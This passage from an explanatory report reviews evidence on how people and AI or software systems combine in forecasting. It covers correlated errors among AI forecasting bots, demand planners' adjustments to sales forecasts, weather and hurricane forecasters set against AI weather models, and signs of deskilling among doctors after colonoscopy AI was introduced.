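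The models are also old, and Spiro gave them only each question and its background. Current systems do their own research, which could make their errors less alike, but many are built on the same few models. Among bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey in spring 2026, the ten with the best results all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Adding more bots did not help in the summer season either. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. Weak bots probably explain much of that drop, but combining many similar bots also does little to reduce the errors they share.

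AI errors could also spread to people. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from AI.

This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when people had had ChatGPT for only two months and had little reason to trust its forecasts. The result is almost no evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better reasons to follow AI.

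People and AI may make the same errors even when nobody copies the AI's forecasts. In Spiro's data, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases across five subject areas. For example, both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but models learn from what people write, so they could easily pick up common misjudgements. When an expert checks an AI's forecast against their own intuition, the two might then agree because both are wrong in the same way.

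A shared AI can make each person more accurate but their combined forecast worse, and the 2023 chatbot trial found tentative signs of this. Suppose ten analysts forecast a country's harvest, with unrelated errors that have a spread of 20 units each. The errors partly cancel, so the average forecast has an error spread of 6.3. Now all ten consult an AI with an error spread of 15 and move 70% of the way towards its forecast. Each analyst's error spread falls to 12.1, but the average forecast's rises to 10.7, because averaging cannot remove the AI error they now share.

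If the AI were better, with an error spread of 6 (about the same as the ten analysts' average forecast), the spread of the combined forecast would fall to 4.6. In this example, sharing an AI helps the group as long as the AI's error spread is below about 8.6. Real analysts share some errors even without an AI, so their unaided average would be less accurate and a somewhat weaker AI could still help.

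The best AI now forecasts about as well as a team of professionals, so an organisation may well get better forecasts on average by giving all its analysts the same system. But it would lose the warning that disagreement among them provides. If nine out of ten analysts forecast a good harvest after consulting the same AI, their agreement provides little more evidence than the AI's forecast alone, and a manager who treats it as nine separate opinions will be far too confident.

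## Company records of planners' changes to demand forecasts

Tournaments mostly score people and AI separately, but in many companies both contribute to the same forecast. Software forecasts the sales of each product, demand planners change some of the forecasts, and the company stores both versions alongside the actual sales. Researchers can therefore compare the planner's forecast with the one the company would have used otherwise. These records go back decades and are the largest body of evidence on forecasters doing their ordinary jobs. For most of that time, however, the software used a simple formula.

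Planners start from the system's forecast, so the records are good evidence of whether their changes improve it, but almost no evidence of whether the system forecasts better than planners would on their own.

### From the system's number to the final one

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, observed how a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer forecast demand. At the start of each month (each week at the retailer), software forecasts every product's sales from its past sales, usually with an average that gives recent sales the most weight. Planners then review the forecasts for important products. At a meeting, forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff discuss promotions, the weather, stock levels and recent errors, and agree on a final forecast. The company uses this forecast to plan production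 and stock, then records actual sales.

Suppose a planner changes four weekly forecasts for a breakfast cereal. The forecast value added is the system's error minus the final forecast's error:

| Reason for the change | System forecast | Final forecast | Actual sales | System error | Final error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 100 | 130 | 120 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Hunch | 100 | 105 | 98 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
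| Large customer closed | 110 | 90 | 85 | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| Promotion | 100 | 140 | 105 | 5 | 35 | −30 |

The average error is 13 units for the system and 14.25 for the final forecasts, so the planner's forecast value added is −1.25 units a week. The planner adjusted the forecast in the right direction three times out of four, but expected far too much from the second promotion. Raising that forecast by 20 units instead of 40 would have made the value added +3.75 units a week.

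Researchers usually express errors as percentages of actual sales so that they can average them across products that sell in very different volumes. This makes forecasts that are too high look worse than forecasts that are too low. A forecast of 150 units is wrong by 200% if the product sells 50, but a forecast of 50 is wrong by only 67% if the product sells 150. Planners who cut forecasts therefore have an advantage on this measure.

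### Big changes, small changes and optimism

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the four-company study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often reduced it. Increases were much less likely to improve accuracy than cuts, and were more often in the wrong direction.

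According to the 2006 paper, planners at the food manufacturer changed 92% of forecasts and those at the other two manufacturers changed just over 60%, while those at the retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

| Adjustment | Average error, system → final | Median error, system → final | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
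| Manufacturers, cuts | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, increases | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, cuts | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20% |

At the manufacturers, increases lowered the median error but raised the average error, mostly because of a minority of very bad increases. The percentage measure exaggerates the difference between increases and cuts, but it can't explain all of it, because increases were also more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues estimated that the most accurate forecast for the manufacturers would have kept about 99% of a cut but only 45% of an increase.

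Optimism is the most likely explanation for the bad increases. Late promotions are less likely, because if sales had risen just a month later than planners expected, few increases made in the following month should have been in the wrong direction, but 43% were.

Some cuts to forecasts may look more accurate than they were, because a company that lowers a forecast may order less stock, run out, and then record the low sales it had predicted.

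In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) put the manufacturers' overall gain at 3.6 percentage points, and say it would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned planners from raising forecasts. But the larger figure seems to be an average over only the forecasts that planners lowered. With a ban, the average gain over all the forecasts that planners changed would have been about 9 points. A ban would also stop planners from allowing for real promotions, and Fildes and Goodwin don't think it is realistic for most companies.

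The researchers think large changes have a better record because planners need nerve to make them. Senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have good information. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. Some small changes seemed to be a "calling card", a way for planners to show that they were doing their job. These changes can't add much error, but they take time. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

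The retailer's increases to its forecasts were so bad that Fildes and Goodwin looked for another explanation. They found that its forecasters were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. Scoring the 550 as a sales forecast is unfair, but the habit is still risky because other managers may mistake the number for expected sales. If the ordering software also adds its own safety margin, the company pays for that margin twice.

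*Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports the same confusion in an experiment with 313 people in Australia and the Netherlands, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. When participants saw a high target for keeping products in stock, they tended to forecast too much demand during promotions. The target should affect how much a company orders, but it doesn't affect how much customers want to buy.

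The forecasting systems in the four-company study were also poor. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than either the system forecasts or the final ones. Planners had good reason to distrust the software, and some of their gains came from correcting faults that a better system would not have had.

### Six studies together

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using one method. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to do harm.

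A result of just over half of products is better than random changes would achieve, because half of those changes would go in the wrong direction and some of the rest would go too far. But the overall figure is a poor guide to any one company. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, report that improvements in accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. A company has to calculate its own forecast value added to know whether its planners help.

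The pooled analysis does more damage to the usual argument for having planners, that they know things the software doesn't. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of such information. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting sales.

One such cue may be a large error in the previous forecast, which *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) lists among the reasons for adjusting. A single large error is often due to chance. Most of the formulas also move the forecast towards the latest sales automatically, so a planner who moves it again may count the same surprise twice. Recurring errors are a much better reason to intervene, yet planners in the four companies also failed to correct these.

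Planners may have had private information even though the evidence that they used it is weak. Three of the four companies' systems had a place for notes, but planners filled it in so erratically that they couldn't use the notes to explain their past changes. Without good notes, researchers have to infer what planners knew from whether their changes made the forecasts more accurate, but a change made for a good reason can still make a forecast less accurate by chance.

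### When the system is an AI

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019, one for each product in each shop on each day. The system was a commercial machine-learning product for predicting sales and had little in common with the language models of 2026. Planners made large increases to the forecasts more often than large cuts. The increases were often inaccurate, while the cuts were generally better. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

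The old bias therefore persisted after the move to AI, but the planners' changes did not produce the average gain seen at most of the earlier companies. This fits the theory that reviewers add less as a system improves. However, the evidence comes from only one retailer, whose planners may have differed from those at the earlier companies.

Having a manager approve planners' changes may not help much. In experiments by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), people acting as supervisors chose between an AI's forecast and a planner's revision. They were too optimistic about the revisions even when they knew how often revisions had improved the forecast.

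People still improve accuracy under some conditions. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) compared different levels of human involvement in machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. Human involvement helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low. It was least likely to help, and could make forecasts worse, when they were short-range and uncertainty was high.

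Fildes and colleagues likewise found that adjustments worked better for products with steadier sales, although people might be expected to help most when sales are hard to predict. Erratic sales offer more false patterns to react to, which may explain the finding. Revilla and colleagues compared products matched on characteristics such as price and turnover, so other differences between the products could explain part of their result.

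Planners may also treat an AI differently from older software. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners corrected forecasts that had been running too high or too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI.

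The researchers think people reacted more strongly because they expected more from AI and were disappointed. The laboratory evidence that the label matters is more convincing than the retailer's records, because the researchers could show people the same performance under both names. In the laboratory, McKinley and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on its own and mattered only when performance was poor. Planners at the retailer made larger changes to the AI's forecasts overall, but they were also getting used to a new system, which could have made them more cautious whatever it was called.

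A strong reaction can be right, such as a large cut when an AI has been forecasting 30% too high. The experiments suggest that planners respond inconsistently to equal errors, which is a fault, but they don't establish whether planners overreact to AI or underreact to older models.

### When less accurate forecasts make more money

Forecast accuracy matters to a company mainly because errors cost money, and some errors cost far more than others. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) measured profit directly in a field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts. An algorithm managed the chain's stock using sales forecasts, which merchants could override for some products but not for others. Allowing overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

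The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the two groups of products had similar margins, stock levels and suppliers beforehand. It therefore provides much better evidence that the overrides caused the gain than ordinary company records do.

Most of the gain came from a small share of the products. In their appendix, Kesavan and colleagues rank products by the previous year's gross margin. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, and the top fifth for 97%. Overrides appeared to reduce profit in three of the lower tenths, though the amounts were small. The merchants overrode forecasts for high-margin and low-margin products at similar rates, about 82% and 79% among established products.

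Overrides were most useful for products whose sales were still growing. For these products, the average squared error was 5.98 with automatic forecasts and 2.35 with overrides, while for established products it was about 2.25 either way. When a part is new, an algorithm has little sales history to learn from, so a merchant who knows which cars need it has more to contribute. Only 521 of the products were still in this growth stage.

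The appendix also provides stronger evidence of useful knowledge than the pooled planning studies. Any change a person makes adds some variation to a forecast, and accuracy improves only if enough of the change offsets the algorithm's error. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the errors but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, for a net reduction of about 1,768. The changes shifted forecasts by only 0.32 units on average, so they did more than correct a constant bias.

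However, accuracy and profit did not always improve together. Overrides raised profit more on products from large suppliers than from small ones, but they did not clearly reduce squared error for either group. Suppose a merchant moves the forecast for a brake disc 5 units closer to demand and the forecast for a fuse 20 units further away, so total error rises by 15 units. If each unit of error means one lost sale, and the company earns $100 on a disc and $2 on a fuse, its profit still rises by 5 × $100 − 20 × $2 = $460.

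The direction of a forecast error also affects profit. A company that runs out of an expensive part loses a sale today, while a leftover part may sell next month, so a forecast that is slightly too high can be more profitable than an accurate one. Leftover fresh food is wasted, so for those products a slightly low forecast may be more profitable.

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profit by 5.77% when they overrode an automated tool's decisions, although they raised it on growing products. In the later experiment, merchants changed only the forecast, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold. People may do better supplying information than making the final calculation, but neither experiment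 compared the two kinds of override, so other differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, found that the value of human judgement depends on how a company combines it with the model. One way is "human-guided learning", in which the algorithm learns how much weight to give the human judgement.

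### Why planners meddle and radiologists defer

Demand planners typically err by changing forecasts that they should have left alone. In many laboratory studies people make the opposite error, as when radiologists accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. But in Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people made needless changes to sales forecasts even when they had no information beyond what the formula used. The kind of task may therefore matter more than whether people are in a laboratory or a company, because people tend to look for explanations when a sales graph is full of random movements.

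Planners' jobs also encourage them to change forecasts. Companies expect people at forecast review meetings to contribute something, and marketing staff have reasons to be optimistic about their own sales promotions. Fildes and Goodwin report a consultant's observation that people in these meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early on, then accept later ones more readily as they tire. Workload also limits changes. The retailer's four forecasters had to produce more than 26,000 forecasts each week, which probably explains why they changed so few.

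Demand planners find out every month how far each of the system's forecasts missed, whereas a radiologist in an experiment may never learn which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. In laboratory forecasting, too, people are less willing to use an algorithm after it has made errors. The stronger reactions to a poorly performing AI in McKinley and colleagues' study fit the same explanation.

Planners see how accurate the forecast was, but they seldom get the feedback that could reduce needless changes, which is whether their own change improved it. The software in the four companies gave no reliable measure of this, and none of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction. That may be why planners can learn to change a better system's forecasts less without learning which changes are worth making. Better displays might not be enough to fix this. In an experiment by Lim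 and O'Connor that Fildes and colleagues describe, people kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

The contrast also comes partly from how researchers collect the evidence. A company's log contains every change, so meddling is easy to find. An unchanged forecast may mean that a planner checked it carefully, trusted it blindly or never opened it, and the log looks the same in each case. Experimenters can plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many people accept them, so deference is much easier for them to find.

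The planning records also contain signs that planners deferred to the system. Among the forecasts that the three manufacturers left unchanged, the system's average error was 60.5%, while repeating the previous month's sales would have given 37.5%. The system's median error was lower, at 13.6% against 22.2%, so most of these forecasts were reasonable and a few were badly wrong. Planners might have caught some of the worst ones by checking the previous month's sales. To find out whether they had checked, a company would need to record which forecasts planners opened, and occasionally ask for their own estimate before showing them the system's.

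## Weather services and the forecaster's changing part

Weather forecasters have worked from computer output since the late 1950s, and weather services have compared their accuracy with the computer's for decades. Few professions offer a longer test of whether experts keep adding accuracy as the machine improves. The records are also easier to interpret than those of demand planners, because a rainfall forecast doesn't affect how much rain falls, while a low sales forecast can itself reduce sales.

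### Snellman's warning

By the 1970s, American forecasters received two kinds of computer guidance. Physics models calculated how the atmosphere would change, and regression equations called model output statistics (MOS) turned the results into local forecasts, such as the probability of rain in a particular city. Some managers wanted people to forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to the computer.

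Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that many forecasters already came to work, put the guidance into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology. Snellman, a senior scientist at the National Weather Service, called this "meteorological cancer". Forecasters had little incentive to depart from the guidance, because they were usually criticised if they did so and were wrong, and seldom praised if they were right.

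The evidence that forecasts had suffered was weak. Accuracy in Chicago slipped slightly over six years and then recovered, and Snellman admitted that he would need more information to blame the decline on the forecasters' passivity. National pressure charts stopped improving after 1969, but the physics model behind them had not improved much either.

A contest in the western states provided better evidence. From December 1975, the regional headquarters sent its offices a weekly table that ranked them by how much their rain probabilities improved on the Brier score of MOS. Using MOS as the baseline made the contest fair to offices in both wet and dry places. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking, but it grew that winter, and for the later forecast periods it was the largest the region had ever recorded.

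Forecasters had probably been making too little effort rather than losing skill, since they could hardly have regained lost skill in one winter. But the result comes from only one winter, with no comparison region. The contest also covered only two places in each office's area, and forecasters may have given those places extra attention. MOS was fairly easy to beat in the West, where its Brier score was only 25% better than that of a forecast based on the usual frequency of rain.

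Snellman wanted forecasters to work with the computer instead of just receiving its output. They would run small local models, look up recent error records and past cases that resembled the day's weather, and watch animated maps. San Francisco, the top office in the contest, already had continuous satellite films, which Snellman thought explained some of its success. Snellman also argued that forecasters needed to practise on ordinary days, because those who accepted the guidance until a crisis came would be as unprepared as athletes who played big games without training.

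### One model or a blend of many

Nearly four decades later, Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured what forecasters added to computer guidance at the American centre that issues national rain and temperature forecasts, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. They scored rain forecasts by dividing the number of correct heavy-rain predictions by the number of times heavy rain was forecast, happened or both. The guidance came from physics models and statistical corrections, and predated today's AI weather models.

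| Human forecast | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain in a day, one day ahead, two decades to 2012 | Two American physics models | People 20–40% better |
| The same, 2008–2012 | European physics model | People 5–15% better |
| The same, 2012 | Blend of many models, corrected for bias | No detectable difference |
| Maximum temperature, 3–7 days ahead, 2007–2012 | MOS issued four hours after the human forecast | People 4–5% better |
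| Maximum temperature, 5–7 days ahead, 2012 | Average of many runs of the European model, corrected for bias | People worse |

People beat every individual model in the table but none of the corrected blends. One likely reason they beat the individual models is that they could see several and choose between them. Since 2004, the centre's temperature forecasters have given each model a weight and then edited the result where necessary. This is valuable when the alternative is a single model, but software can also weight models and correct their usual errors at the same time. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright note that simple averages of MOS forecasts had already done particularly well against people in forecasting contests in the 1990s.

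Forecasters kept their lead over individual models as the models improved. Between 1993 and 2012 the main American model's score for forecasting an inch of rain rose from 0.14 to 0.25, and the forecasters' score rose with it. At its long-term rate of progress, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' latest score, compared with 14 years in a similar calculation for 2001. The forecasters' lead over the European model nearly doubled in five years, which Novak and colleagues attribute partly to forecasters starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confident. For temperature, the human gain over guidance shrank over 30 years, then recovered to about 5%.

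A weather service that compared its forecasters only with a single model would therefore have concluded that they were as valuable as ever, when a blend of models could already match them. However, the comparison with blends covers only rain and temperature over a year or two, and good blends did not yet exist for wind, cloud or visibility.

### Whether people help most in unusual weather

Forecasters often say that they are most useful on the few days when the weather is dangerous or strange. Temperature records offer some support for this. Forecasters' small changes to MOS temperatures improved them by about 5%, while changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C) improved them by about 15%. Demand planners' large changes also did better than their small ones. However, MOS relied on a single American model here. If forecasters made their largest changes when other models disagreed with it, a blend of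 models might have made much the same correction.

For extreme rain of three inches in a day, forecasters clearly beat some of the single models one day ahead but did no better than the blend. Three days ahead, they were not detectably better than any of the leading models. So people added more to a single model's forecast in some kinds of severe weather, but these results don't show that they improved on the best guidance.

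Forecasters may do better with low cloud and fog, which can close an airport. In Snellman's figures for 16 airports in 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. The two scored about equally on the weather service's standard measure because it gave little weight to the bad conditions that matter most to pilots. Although these figures are old, computers still have difficulty predicting fog and cloud.

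### From editing numbers to giving advice

As the guidance improved, meteorologists began to describe their job differently. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) summarise four webinars and four panel discussions held for the American Meteorological Society's centenary. They ask whether editing an automated forecast is "really 'forecasting'" and expect forecasters to edit less, and eventually to intervene only in high-impact weather.

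Forecasters have two remaining jobs. They check the automated output, looking for bad observations, models that started from the wrong conditions, and events unlike anything in an AI's training data. They also advise people who have to act, such as emergency managers or school superintendents deciding what to do about snow. One office's snow briefing gave the most likely depth, a minimum depth to expect and a worst case, so that each user could prepare for the risk that concerned them.

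Advice of this kind can justify a forecaster's salary even if the forecaster doesn't make the numbers more accurate. But the checking still requires someone who can tell when the numbers are wrong. Stuart and colleagues warn that detailed models now produce images so similar to real radar that a forecaster can be lulled into accepting them as fact. They insist that forecasters must keep their analytical skills, although the new job gives them fewer daily reasons to use them. The paper is a statement of professional opinion, mostly from meteorologists, who have an interest in the profession's survival.

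### AI models in daily service

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Germany's weather service has had one, AICON, in full operation since 2 March 2026 and bases its official warnings partly on the model's output. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues report in *AICON* (2026) that forecasters compared the model with others almost daily from September 2025. The forecasters found it useful and very similar in quality to ICON, the service's physics model, for forecasts up to three days ahead. They also noticed that it tended to underpredict strong winds and other extremes.

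The developers published no scores for the forecasters' assessment, but they found similar faults in their own tests. AICON's forecasts made Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm in April 2026, much too weak, even weaker than ICON's did. In forecasts more than about three days ahead, AICON also produced spurious heavy rain at the same points along coastlines. A forecaster who knows about these faults can allow for them.

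That advantage may not last, because programmers can often correct a fault that people can describe. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives the example of the European weather centre, whose AI model badly underestimated hurricane strength. In August 2026 the centre introduced a simple correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. People have more room to help in unusual weather, because programmers have few past cases from which to estimate a correction.

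Forecasters want to find such faults before they rely on a model. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held with 50 duty forecasters in 2024 and 2025. Forecasters in Bergen and Oslo were asked what it would take to trust an AI forecast as much as one from a physics model. They wanted the AI to perform at least as well in the conditions that matter for their decisions, and they wanted to see case studies of extreme weather. They also wanted to run it alongside the old models for at least 6 to 12 months. Germany's six-month trial was at the short end of that range and did not include a full summer.

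The forecasters judged their existing models confidently, often rating fog and cloud forecasts as poor, and several of their criticisms matched known weaknesses. They had learned to judge the models mainly by comparing forecasts with the weather on their own shifts. Some asked for a tool to look up how models had performed in similar past situations, which is close to what Snellman proposed in 1977. The workshops recorded opinions but did not measure whether forecasters who know a model's weaknesses improve its forecasts.

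### Hurricane forecasters against DeepMind

*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, which people make, with those of a leading AI model from Google DeepMind. In the Atlantic, the model was slightly better at predicting a storm's path up to three days ahead, and the two were about equally accurate at predicting its strength. In the eastern Pacific, the model's path forecasts were better from two to five days ahead, even though the official forecasts there set records for accuracy.

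The AI kept its lead in 2026. Local 10 reports that, up to 6 September, the AI's forecasts of storm paths beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days ahead, and the two were again equally accurate on storm strength.

The forecasters had begun using the AI's output during 2025, so their forecast value added can be measured against the AI's predictions of storm paths, and it was negative. They considered the AI's forecasts alongside those of many other models rather than starting from them, so they were not simply making the AI's forecasts worse. In its first season, the AI had no long record to justify giving it much weight, though this was a weaker excuse in 2026.

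Forecasters also have a reason not to follow the latest model output. A computer forecast can swing back and forth every few hours, which makes it hard for officials to plan an evacuation, so the centre prefers gradual changes and accepts some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts were more accurate overall but jumped around far more than the official ones. But from 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were both steadier and more accurate than those of several leading models. AI can also make forecasts steadier, since AICON's successive forecasts were more consistent than those of the physics model it accompanies.

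In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but the National Hurricane Center's own figures for storm paths in 2025 contradict this. His better argument is that AI and physics models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters learn something from having both. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, may be an example. According to NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, the official forecasts of Melissa's path had about half the usual error, and DeepMind's AI forecasts were as good or slightly better. The AI probably helped the forecasters, but it is impossible to tell from one storm how they would have done without it.

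A formula can also take advantage of the differences between models' errors. In the 2026 figures, the most accurate forecasts of storm strength came from a program that combines several models and corrects their biases.

The strongest evidence for human judgement comes from forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 55 km/h) in a day. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasters predicted more of these episodes than the models did, and scored better when false alarms were counted. But the centre used DeepMind's model only in the last of those seasons, so the result is weak evidence on whether people can still beat the best AI in these cases.

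### Skill and feedback

The fear that forecasters will lose their skills is much older than the AI models, though the examples here are opinions rather than tests of skill. Snellman quoted a retired British meteorologist who regretted the end of daily discussions of the weather map and wondered whether younger forecasters understood the atmosphere as well as their predecessors had. Novak and colleagues cite Lance Bosart's 2003 argument that automation may erode forecasters' ability to recognise when they should depart from the guidance.

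The scores from the western contest, the Weather Prediction Center and the Hurricane Center cannot show whether forecasters' own skill has declined, because the forecasters had computer guidance in front of them. Their lead over the guidance may have shrunk only because the guidance improved. Their skill could also decline while the lead holds steady, since someone who can no longer analyse a weather map might still choose well between good models.

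The quick recovery in the 1975 contest is also only limited reassurance. MOS had been in routine use only since 1972, so many of those forecasters had presumably learned the job without it, much as the first plant monitors Bainbridge described had learned to run a plant by hand.

Even so, weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning. The Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, and learns the outcome within five days. It issued 538 forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. It also compares its errors with those of a simple statistical model that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and how past storms moved. If that model does badly too, the storms were probably hard to predict. An analyst of wars or elections has far fewer similar cases and no baseline as good. The analyst's forecast may also change the outcome, for instance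 if a government acts to prevent a predicted coup. In business strategy, nobody sees what would have happened under the plan the company rejected.

But forecasters do not always get useful feedback, even when the outcome is known quickly. The Norwegian forecasters asked for automatic scores of their past forecasts, and said that their institute mostly checked its orange and red warnings and neglected the more common yellow ones. Forecasters also get much less practice with dangerous weather. The Atlantic had only 23 episodes of rapid intensification in 2025, so each forecaster may have handled just a few that season. Hurricane forecasters therefore learn almost as slowly as political analysts in the cases where human judgement could matter most.

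## Studies of skill when AI help is absent

Researchers can't tell from weather records whether forecasters' unaided skill has declined. They can find out only by taking the help away, and the studies that have done this mostly tested doctors, pilots, programmers and school students.

### Three effects that look alike

Someone who does badly when the AI is off may have lost a skill, never learned it, or got used to making less effort. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the term "never-skilling" for the second case. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a person picks up bad habits from the AI's errors.

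| Effect | Comparison that detects it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | The same experienced people unaided, before AI and after long use, alongside colleagues who never had it | Scores stay low even when people try hard and know no help is coming |
| Never acquiring it | Newcomers trained with AI and newcomers trained without it, all tested unaided | The group trained with AI scores lower |
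| Making less effort | The same people with and without AI available, over the same weeks | People search less with AI, and recover quickly once it is gone or the stakes rise |

Reduced effort and missing skill need different remedies. A bonus or a league table may restore effort within weeks, as the 1975 contest among American weather offices seemed to do, but it can't give forecasters a skill they never had.

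### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after each centre installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In an earlier randomised trial, this narrow image-recognition tool had raised detection by about a fifth.

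After installation, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% before installation to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

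The detection rate was also low with the AI on, at 25.3%. If the AI raised detection by a fifth, as it had in the earlier trial, the doctors would have found adenomas in only about 21% of those patients without it. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The doctors may have become less careful in both cases, but a change in patients or working conditions would have produced the same pattern.

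Conditions at the centres changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors with busier schedules may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also said that hospitals often reorganise work when they install new technology, and doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months.

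Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred and had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Inspection times would have helped to show whether doctors were hurrying or noticing less in the same amount of time.

The study also gives little sign that doctors missed the most dangerous growths. They found about the same average number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in 0.8% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and 1.2% afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

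Those who wrote letters to the journal accepted the fall in detection and argued about what it meant. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They thought this was safe only if hospitals preserved the skills doctors need when the AI fails. The study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so reallocation is only a possible explanation.

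In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that the study might understate the problem because it excluded sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth that is harder to see. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that this was possible, described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

### After the AI is gone

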